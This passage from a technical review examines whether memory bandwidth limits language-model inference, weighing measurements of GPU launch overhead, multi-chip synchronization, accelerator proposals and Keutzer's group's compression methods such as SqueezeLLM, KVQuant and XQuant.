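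Chen's explanation is launch overhead, the time the CPU needs to start each of the hundreds of small GPU programs in a decoding step. This overhead hardly matters on a slow card, because the GPU is still reading memory, but a fast card finishes each program so quickly that it has to wait for the next. To test this, Chen used CUDA Graphs, an Nvidia feature that records the whole sequence of programs once and replays it without separate launches. Across ten sessions, the H100's step time fell from 14.83 to 11.78 milliseconds, a speed-up of 1.26x. The speed-up on the L4 was 1.03x.

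The contrast between the two cards is good evidence that launch overhead exists and matters more on fast hardware, but launch overhead doesn't explain most of the gap. The H100 should take about 4.6 milliseconds to read the model's 15.2 GB of weights and its small cache. The original step took about 10.2 milliseconds longer than that, and CUDA Graphs removed only 3.05 milliseconds of the excess. If launch overhead were the main cause, longer contexts should also bring a GPU closer to its bandwidth limit, because it reads more memory per launch. Most of the GPUs and models instead moved further from the limit. On the L4, Mistral-7B dropped from 74% at 2,048 tokens to 35% at 16,384. Inefficient cache handling by the software seems a likelier cause there, though Chen did not test for it.

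The two studies are compatible because they measured different workloads. Yu and colleagues studied a single operation that streams a lot of data, while Chen studied everything a small model does between one token and the next. Chen also used general-purpose software, whereas serving systems on this class of GPU already use CUDA Graphs. But launch overhead also affects optimized code. LMSYS's *Chasing the Batch-1 Floor* (2026) describes work to speed up single requests on four Blackwell GPUs, Nvidia's generation after the H100, and notes that there is no batch over which to spread the launch overhead.

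Batching reduces launch overhead per token, as well as weight traffic. In Chen's test, going from one request to four lengthened the H100's step by only 25%, so the chip produced 3.2 times as many tokens per second. Launch overhead therefore matters mostly where batching is impossible, as in a robot that waits for each token.

Arithmetic units can sit idle for reasons other than limited memory bandwidth, so idle units do not prove that there is a memory wall. In *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026) profiled four models on a version of the H100 that needs 214 operations per byte to stay busy. Its matrix units process rows in blocks of 64, and decoding supplies one row per request, so at batch sizes from 1 to 8, only 1.6% to 12.5% of a block is real work and the rest is padding. More bandwidth would not fill those blocks. Siavashi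 and colleagues still class decoding as limited by memory bandwidth, but they find several causes of low utilization, each with a different remedy. High memory bandwidth use, which Recasens and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both measured, is better evidence for the memory wall than low compute use.

### Memory capacity and waiting between chips

Large models need many chips, which adds two limits that a single-chip test can't show. Davies and colleagues studied these limits with a mathematical model called LIMINAL. It estimates the time per token by taking the longer of the arithmetic time and the memory time, then adding the time chips spend waiting for one another. In a revised version of the paper, *LIMINAL* (2025), they report an average error of 7.6% against existing hardware. LIMINAL assumes that chips fetch data in advance almost perfectly and that software overhead is negligible,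 which Chen's results call into question for small models on fast GPUs.

Memory capacity is the first limit in their account, since a system that can't hold the weights and caches can't serve the model. Bandwidth is the next. For one user of Llama 405B with a 4,000-token context, eight chips with 4 TB/s each produce 86 tokens per second, and 128 such chips produce 776, which is nine times the speed with 16 times the bandwidth.

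Most of the shortfall comes from synchronization. When a layer is spread over many chips, they have to combine their partial results before continuing. LIMINAL assumes three such exchanges per layer, each taking 1.5 microseconds in a large system. Llama 405B has 126 layers, so synchronization takes 0.57 of the 1.29 milliseconds spent on each token. Faster memory cannot shorten that time. Davies and colleagues calculate that four times the memory bandwidth would make the model about three times as fast for each user, with diminishing returns beyond that.

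Ma and Patterson (2026), writing from Google, reach a similar view in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. David Patterson also co-wrote the Berkeley View. They argue for research priorities and report no new measurements of running models. They call decoding inherently memory-bound and say that most recent trends in AI add to the demand for memory, including reasoning models, longer contexts and mixture-of-experts models, which hold many sub-networks and use a few at a time.

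*AI and Memory Wall* tracked how slowly interconnect bandwidth has grown, but Ma and Patterson argue that interconnect latency matters more in decoding, because chips exchange small messages very often. The synchronization delays in LIMINAL support their argument.

The two groups differ somewhat on chips that keep the whole model in SRAM, the fast memory on the chip itself. Ma and Patterson call this approach insufficient and note that the companies Cerebras and Groq tried it but later had to add external DRAM. Davies and colleagues find that it can give individual users very fast answers but needs so many chips that DRAM is up to about ten times as efficient when users can accept slower ones.

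### Proposals for redesigned accelerators

Gholami, Keutzer and their co-authors propose an accelerator somewhere between a CPU and a GPU. It would trade some peak compute for better caches and more DRAM, possibly in several tiers with different bandwidths. With more memory on each chip, a model would need fewer chips and less communication between them. The proposal is a single paragraph, without a detailed design or an estimate of the accelerator's speed.

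Ma and Patterson make four more specific proposals:

| Proposal | Expected benefit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash memory like HBM | 10 times the capacity, with similar read bandwidth | Slow reads in large blocks, and wear from writing |
| Processing near memory, on separate chips | 2 to 5 times the bandwidth per watt | Less bandwidth and more power use than with processors inside the memory chips |
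| Stacking memory and logic vertically | More bandwidth for less power | Cooling |
| Low-latency interconnect | Less waiting between chips | Possibly lower interconnect bandwidth |

High-bandwidth flash is the closest to the tiered memory in the Berkeley proposal. Ma and Patterson estimate that one stack would hold 512 GB, compared with 48 GB for a stack of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM. It suits weights, which don't change while a model is running, but not the KV cache, which grows with every token and would wear the flash out. *TileLens* (2026) points out that large blocks also waste some of the bandwidth, because a chip that has to read 4 KB at a time reads data it doesn't need.

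The evidence favours giving up some compute. Davies and colleagues calculate that decoding in small batches uses at most 1% of the arithmetic capacity. Ma and Patterson suggest running the logic in stacked chips at a low clock speed, which also makes them easier to cool. Yu and colleagues go furthest and would replace the GPU's compute dies with more memory stacks, each with a small processor at its base. Compared with an H100, they estimate 15.5 times lower latency for attention and 6.9 times lower energy use. Much of the speed gain probably comes from the memory itself, since the design has 16 stacks and the H100 has five of an older type.

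Better caches look like a mistake for decoding. A cache helps when a program soon needs the same data again, but decoding reads through gigabytes of weights and keys before it needs any of them again. Recasens and colleagues found that the H100's larger cache supplied under 2% of the data that attention requested from it. Yu and colleagues measured about 13% for Qwen3-235B at batch size 16, falling below 1% on longer texts, while the cache consumed 130 watts. Their own design has no such cache. The Berkeley group based its suggestion of better caches on CPUs, whose caches help with recommendation systems, and the suggestion may still be right for those systems.

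A chip with less compute would process prompts more slowly, since that step does need the arithmetic. But according to Ma and Patterson, operators already often run prompt processing and decoding on different servers, so a chip built for decoding would not have to be good at both. Nvidia is also moving toward dividing the work between different chips. Yu and colleagues describe its next platform as keeping attention on GPUs and sending other layers to a second kind of chip.

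## Experiments in moving less data

The measurements so far record what a chip does while it runs a model. An experiment can also change how much data the chip has to move. If data movement is the limit, moving fewer bytes should speed a model up even when the arithmetic stays the same or grows. Keutzer and his co-authors have published many such results since 2015, although they were usually trying to make models more efficient, not to test the memory wall. Some of the papers give timings from real runs, while others give only counted or calculated bytes, which are much weaker evidence about speed.

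### SqueezeNet

In *SqueezeNet*, Iandola, Han and colleagues (2016) tried to use far fewer parameters to match AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest. An image network passes data between layers as channels, grids of numbers that each record one feature of the picture. A three-by-three-pixel filter needs nine weights for each channel it reads, while a single-pixel filter needs one. SqueezeNet's building block, the fire module, first uses a few single-pixel filters to squeeze its input into fewer channels, then expands the result with both single-pixel and three-by-three-pixel filters.

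SqueezeNet's first fire module takes in 96 channels, squeezes them to 16 and expands those to 128, using 11,920 parameters. An ordinary layer of 3×3 filters with the same input and output would need about 110,700. SqueezeNet also leaves out AlexNet's fully connected layers, one of which has 14 times as many parameters as all of SqueezeNet. SqueezeNet takes up 4.8 MB and classifies 57.5% of images correctly, compared with 240 MB and 57.2% for AlexNet.

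A neural network with fewer parameters doesn't always use less energy. In *Designing Energy-Efficient Convolutional Neural Networks using Energy-Aware Pruning* (2016), Yang, Chen and Sze at MIT estimated that SqueezeNet uses 33% more energy per image than AlexNet. SqueezeNet does about 22% more arithmetic, and its channels stay large until the last few layers to preserve accuracy, so the chip has to move a lot of intermediate data. Removing two thirds of SqueezeNet's weights cut the estimated energy by only 13%.

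That comparison favours AlexNet because it assumes batches of more than 40 images, where AlexNet's many weights matter less than at the batch size of 1 that is usual in phones and cars. In *Small Neural Nets Are Beautiful*, Iandola and Keutzer (2017) wrote that an off-chip memory access uses 100 times as much energy as an arithmetic operation. At that rate, fetching AlexNet's 61 million weights for a single image uses as much energy as 6.1 billion operations, more than the 5.3 billion that Yang and colleagues estimated for SqueezeNet's total energy use. SqueezeNet therefore probably does save energy at a batch size of 1.

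At first the group measured only model size, so the original result gives no direct evidence about speed. By 2017 several software frameworks included SqueezeNet, but Iandola and Keutzer conceded that its accuracy had fallen behind and that it did too much arithmetic, a problem that Google's newer MobileNets addressed.

### Training across many machines

When many chips train a network together, each usually holds a full copy of it and processes part of the batch. Each chip computes a gradient, a list of corrections with one number per parameter, and the chips exchange and add up their gradients before the next step. A gradient is the same size however many images it covers. Quadrupling the batch size therefore cuts the number of exchanges in one pass through the data to a quarter, without changing the amount of arithmetic.

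In *FireCaffe* (2015), Iandola, Ashraf and colleagues trained an image network called Network-in-Network on 32 GPUs of the Titan supercomputer. Raising the batch size from 256 to 1,024 cut training time from 11 hours to 6, while accuracy fell from 58.9% to 58.6%. Both runs made 47 passes through the data.

The times fit the communication explanation well. One GPU needed 5.8 days, so 32 GPUs that shared the arithmetic perfectly would take 4.35 hours. If communication took the other 1.65 hours at the larger batch size, it should have taken four times as long at the smaller one, for a total of 10.95 hours. The fit may be partly luck, because Iandola and colleagues report that communication and computation took about equally long at the larger size, and bigger batches can also make each GPU more efficient. Even so, nearly halving the training time with the same arithmetic is strong evidence that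 the interconnect was a major limit.

FireCaffe also changed how the GPUs combine their gradients. If every GPU sends its gradient to one server, the communication time grows in proportion to the number of GPUs. FireCaffe adds the gradients in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, until one total remains, so the time grows only with the logarithm of the number of GPUs. For 128 GPUs, communication takes as long as 14 transfers instead of 128. On 128 GPUs, FireCaffe trained GoogLeNet, a deeper image network, 47 times as fast as on one GPU, with the same accuracy.

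Larger batches can make a network less accurate. The network takes fewer steps, so each step has to be bigger, and steps that are too big spoil the training. With the usual remedies, ResNet-50, a standard image network, reached only 56% accuracy at a batch size of 32,000, instead of about 73%. You, Zhang and colleagues (2017) avoided most of this loss in *ImageNet Training in Minutes* by using LARS, an existing method that sets the step size separately for each layer. Training ResNet-50 took them 60 minutes on 512 Intel processors and 20 minutes on 2,048, so four times as many processors gave three times the speed.

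The LAMB optimizer extended layer-by-layer step sizes to language models. In *Large Batch Optimization for Deep Learning* (2019), Yang You and colleagues used it to train BERT with a batch size of about 64,000 and cut the training time from 3 days to 76 minutes. This is a less direct test than FireCaffe's, because such large batches are meant to spread the work over more chips, which also adds arithmetic capacity.

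Microsoft's DeepSpeed software, Nvidia's code for training BERT and the MLPerf benchmark all adopted LAMB. But *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) reports that Adam, the standard optimizer, scored higher than LAMB when carefully tuned, using the same number of steps and a batch size of 32,768. The large batches evidently mattered more than LAMB did.

### SqueezeLLM

For language models, the group turned to the weights. Kim, Hooper and colleagues (2023), in *SqueezeLLM*, compressed Meta's LLaMA models from 16 bits per weight to about 3. Three bits can represent only eight different values, which most methods space evenly. SqueezeLLM chooses eight values for each row of a weight matrix so as to minimise

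Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − Q(wᵢ))²

where wᵢ is a weight, Q(wᵢ) is its rounded value and Fᵢ is the weight's average squared gradient over some sample texts. A large Fᵢ means that a small error in that weight does a lot of damage, so the eight values settle close to the sensitive weights.

The idea of weighting errors by sensitivity goes back to the group's HAWQ (2019), which estimated how sharply a network's error rises when each layer's weights change and gave more bits to the most sensitive layers.

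A few extreme weights also make rounding harder, because they stretch the range that the eight values have to cover. About 99.9% of the weights in LLaMA-7B lie within a tenth of the full range. SqueezeLLM can therefore keep the outliers and the most sensitive weights, 0.45% of the total, at 16 bits in a separate sparse matrix that stores only those weights and their positions.

SqueezeLLM is a good test of the memory argument because the GPU turns each compressed weight back into a 16-bit number before using it. The chip does all the original arithmetic, plus the conversion. Kim and colleagues timed the models on an A6000 GPU while they generated 128 tokens. The table compares the time saved, without the sparse matrix, with the time that the card's memory (0.77 TB/s) would need to deliver the missing gigabytes 128 times:

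| Model | Memory | Time | Expected saving | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 12.7 → 2.9 GB | 3.2 → 1.5 s | 1.6 s | 1.7 s |
| LLaMA-13B | 24.6 → 5.4 GB | 5.6 → 2.4 s | 3.2 s | 3.2 s |

This very close agreement is the best evidence for the memory wall in Keutzer's own experiments. It also explains why cutting the memory more than fourfold only doubled the speed. About 1.1 seconds of LLaMA-7B's original time was not spent reading weights, so compression didn't reduce it. That time probably includes the launch overhead that Chen later measured.

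Speed also depends on where the data is stored in memory. The group tested a version of GPTQ, a rival method, that used almost the same amount of memory (3.0 GB) but took 13.7 seconds, four times as long as the uncompressed model. It was slow because the GPU had to look up scaling factors scattered around its memory.

Compression reduced accuracy somewhat. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 7.08 to 7.75 for LLaMA-7B. The sparse matrix brought it down to 7.56 but added 0.2 seconds. With evenly spaced values, perplexity was 28.26. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, a 7-billion-parameter chat model fell from 39.1% to 37.7% even with the sparse matrix. Kim and colleagues call compression to 3 bits lossless in their abstract, which is too generous, though the chat model lost no accuracy at 4 bits. They limit their claim about bandwidth to a batch size of 1.

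### KVQuant

For LLaMA-7B, the KV cache for 128,000 tokens takes 64 GB at 16 bits, about five times as much as the weights. *KVQuant* (Hooper, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compressed it to about 3 bits per number.

Keys are hard to round because a few of their channels (positions in the list of numbers) hold much larger values than the rest. These outliers stay in the same channels from one token to the next, so KVQuant gives each channel its own scale. It also stores the keys before the model applies its position encoding, which rotates pairs of channels and makes the outliers less consistent. Following SqueezeLLM, KVQuant rounds to unevenly spaced values and keeps 1% of the numbers separately at higher precision. Together, these methods shrink the 64 GB cache to 13.3 GB and raise perplexity only from 5.68 to 5.75.

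The "10 million context length" in the paper's title is the number of tokens whose cache would fit in the memory of eight A100 GPUs, regardless of how long an input the model can use. The accuracy tests stop at about 32,000 tokens. Fitting 10 million tokens requires a 2-bit version that does not store outliers separately, which has a perplexity of 7.23.

The group timed single multiplications on an A6000, using a 4-bit version, but did not report how much faster a whole model runs. With 16,000 tokens in the cache, the multiplication with the keys took 126 microseconds instead of 219, so it was 1.7x faster with data 3.7 times smaller. With 2,000 tokens, the speed-up was at most 1.3x. The card could read the compressed keys in about 47 microseconds, so unpacking the numbers and related work probably took up most of the 126. Hooper and colleagues had argued that unpacking would add no delay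 because the chip is waiting for memory anyway, but memory may no longer be the main limit once the data are small enough.

Perplexity also understated the damage. On RULER, a set of tasks that require a model to find and combine facts in long texts, the average score fell from 56.4 to 53.7 at 3 bits. It fell to 36.5 at 2 bits with the outliers kept, although that version's perplexity looked acceptable.

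### XQuant

*XQUANT* (Tomar, Hooper and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest test of the five because it deliberately adds a lot of arithmetic. A layer computes its keys and values by multiplying its input by two matrices. *XQUANT* stores the input in a few bits and repeats the multiplications whenever the model needs the keys and values. In older models such as Llama-2-7B, the input is the same size as the keys alone, so storing it takes half the memory of storing both keys and values. With 4-bit inputs, the cache shrinks 7.7-fold and perplexity rises from 5.47 to 5.54. KIVI, which compresses the keys and values directly, has a perplexity of 6.42 with about the same memory.

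To generate one token, the model has to recompute the keys and values of every earlier token. If each token's input has d numbers and the context has l tokens, this takes 4ld² operations per layer, compared with about 24d² for the layer's ordinary weight multiplications. At 2,300 tokens, the recomputation takes about 380 times as much arithmetic as those multiplications.

Tomar and colleagues report no speed measurements. They calculate that an H100 could do the extra recomputation while it waits for the weights to load, if the context is no longer than about 2,300 tokens. At that length, however, an uncompressed cache is only about 9% as large as the weights, so shrinking it can barely speed up a single request. Batching doesn't help, because each request needs its own recomputation and the 2,300-token limit therefore applies to the whole batch combined.

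In longer contexts, XQuant would make this model slower. Recomputing a token's keys and values takes 4,096 operations for every byte of uncompressed cache it replaces, but the H100 in the paper's example can do only 378 operations in the time it takes to read a byte. Recomputation would therefore take about 11 times as long as reading the original data. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit compute per unit of bandwidth grew 32.5% a year. At that rate, hardware would need more than eight years to close the gap. Tomar and colleagues present XQuant as a bet on future chips and acknowledge that it may increase delay on current ones.

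In newer models, recomputation takes less compute, but XQuant no longer halves memory use. These models use grouped-query attention, which shares keys and values, so their cache is already smaller than the layer's input. XQuant first shrinks the input to the size of the keys and values. For Llama-3.1-8B, this raises the limit below which recomputation adds no time to 40,600 tokens. XQuant's remaining advantage over ordinary cache compression is accuracy. At 2 bits, its perplexity is 7.74, compared with 9.95 for KIVI and 6.24 without compression.

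A variant called XQuant-CL stores only the difference between each layer's input and the previous layer's, which is usually small. It shrinks Llama-2-7B's cache 12.5-fold with a perplexity of 5.57. KVQuant uses almost twice as much memory and has a worse perplexity of 5.99. But XQuant-CL rebuilds each input from a running total, which the chip also reads from memory. By the paper's formulas, the 2-bit version moves at least 1.5 times as much data as an ordinary 2-bit cache. XQuant-CL therefore saves memory capacity but uses more bandwidth.

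### Later methods and frontier systems

XQuant-CL is now more accurate than KVQuant for the same amount of memory, and *AnTKV* (2025) describes a rival method that uses less than one bit per number. Model designers have adopted a simpler approach. Tomar and colleagues note that the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families all use grouped-query attention, which makes the cache smaller from the start. Keutzer's group has also worked on reading only the relevant parts of the cache (Squeezed Attention), letting a small model draft text for a large one to correct (Big Little Decoder) and removing unneeded parts of trained models (Transformer pruning).

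The group's recent work moves the arithmetic to the data. In *LLM Inference in a Flash!*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose running language models inside flash memory that can do simple calculations. The design uses integers throughout because such chips handle floating-point numbers poorly, which rules out SqueezeLLM's conversion back to 16 bits. To avoid wearing out the flash, it stores a fixed dictionary of vectors there and represents each new key or value as a combination of a few of them. This cuts the traffic for the changing part of the cache 15-fold. Using a model of the hardware rather than a working device, Zhao and colleagues calculate that the design would be 3.1 times as fast as a DRAM-based system with short contexts and 4.4 times as fast with long ones.

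These experiments don't show how well the methods would work on a frontier system. The language models had at most 70 billion parameters, and the accuracy tests relied heavily on perplexity. XQuant's test on maths problems used a model that solved only 13% of them before compression, so it shows little about how compression would affect a strong reasoner. A reasoning model also rereads its compressed cache at every step of a long answer, so small errors might build up.

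The speed-ups would probably be smaller too, because companies serve many users at once. In the earlier example of Llama 405B with 32 users and 64,000 tokens each, every new token requires 11.8 GB of weight traffic and 15.75 GB of cache traffic at 8 bits. Compressing the weights to 3 bits would lower the total from 27.5 to 20.2 GB, for a speed-up of at most 1.4x. Compressing the cache instead would lower it to 17.7 GB, for at most 1.6x. Both figures assume that unpacking takes no time and that the several chips needed to run a model this large never wait for one another.
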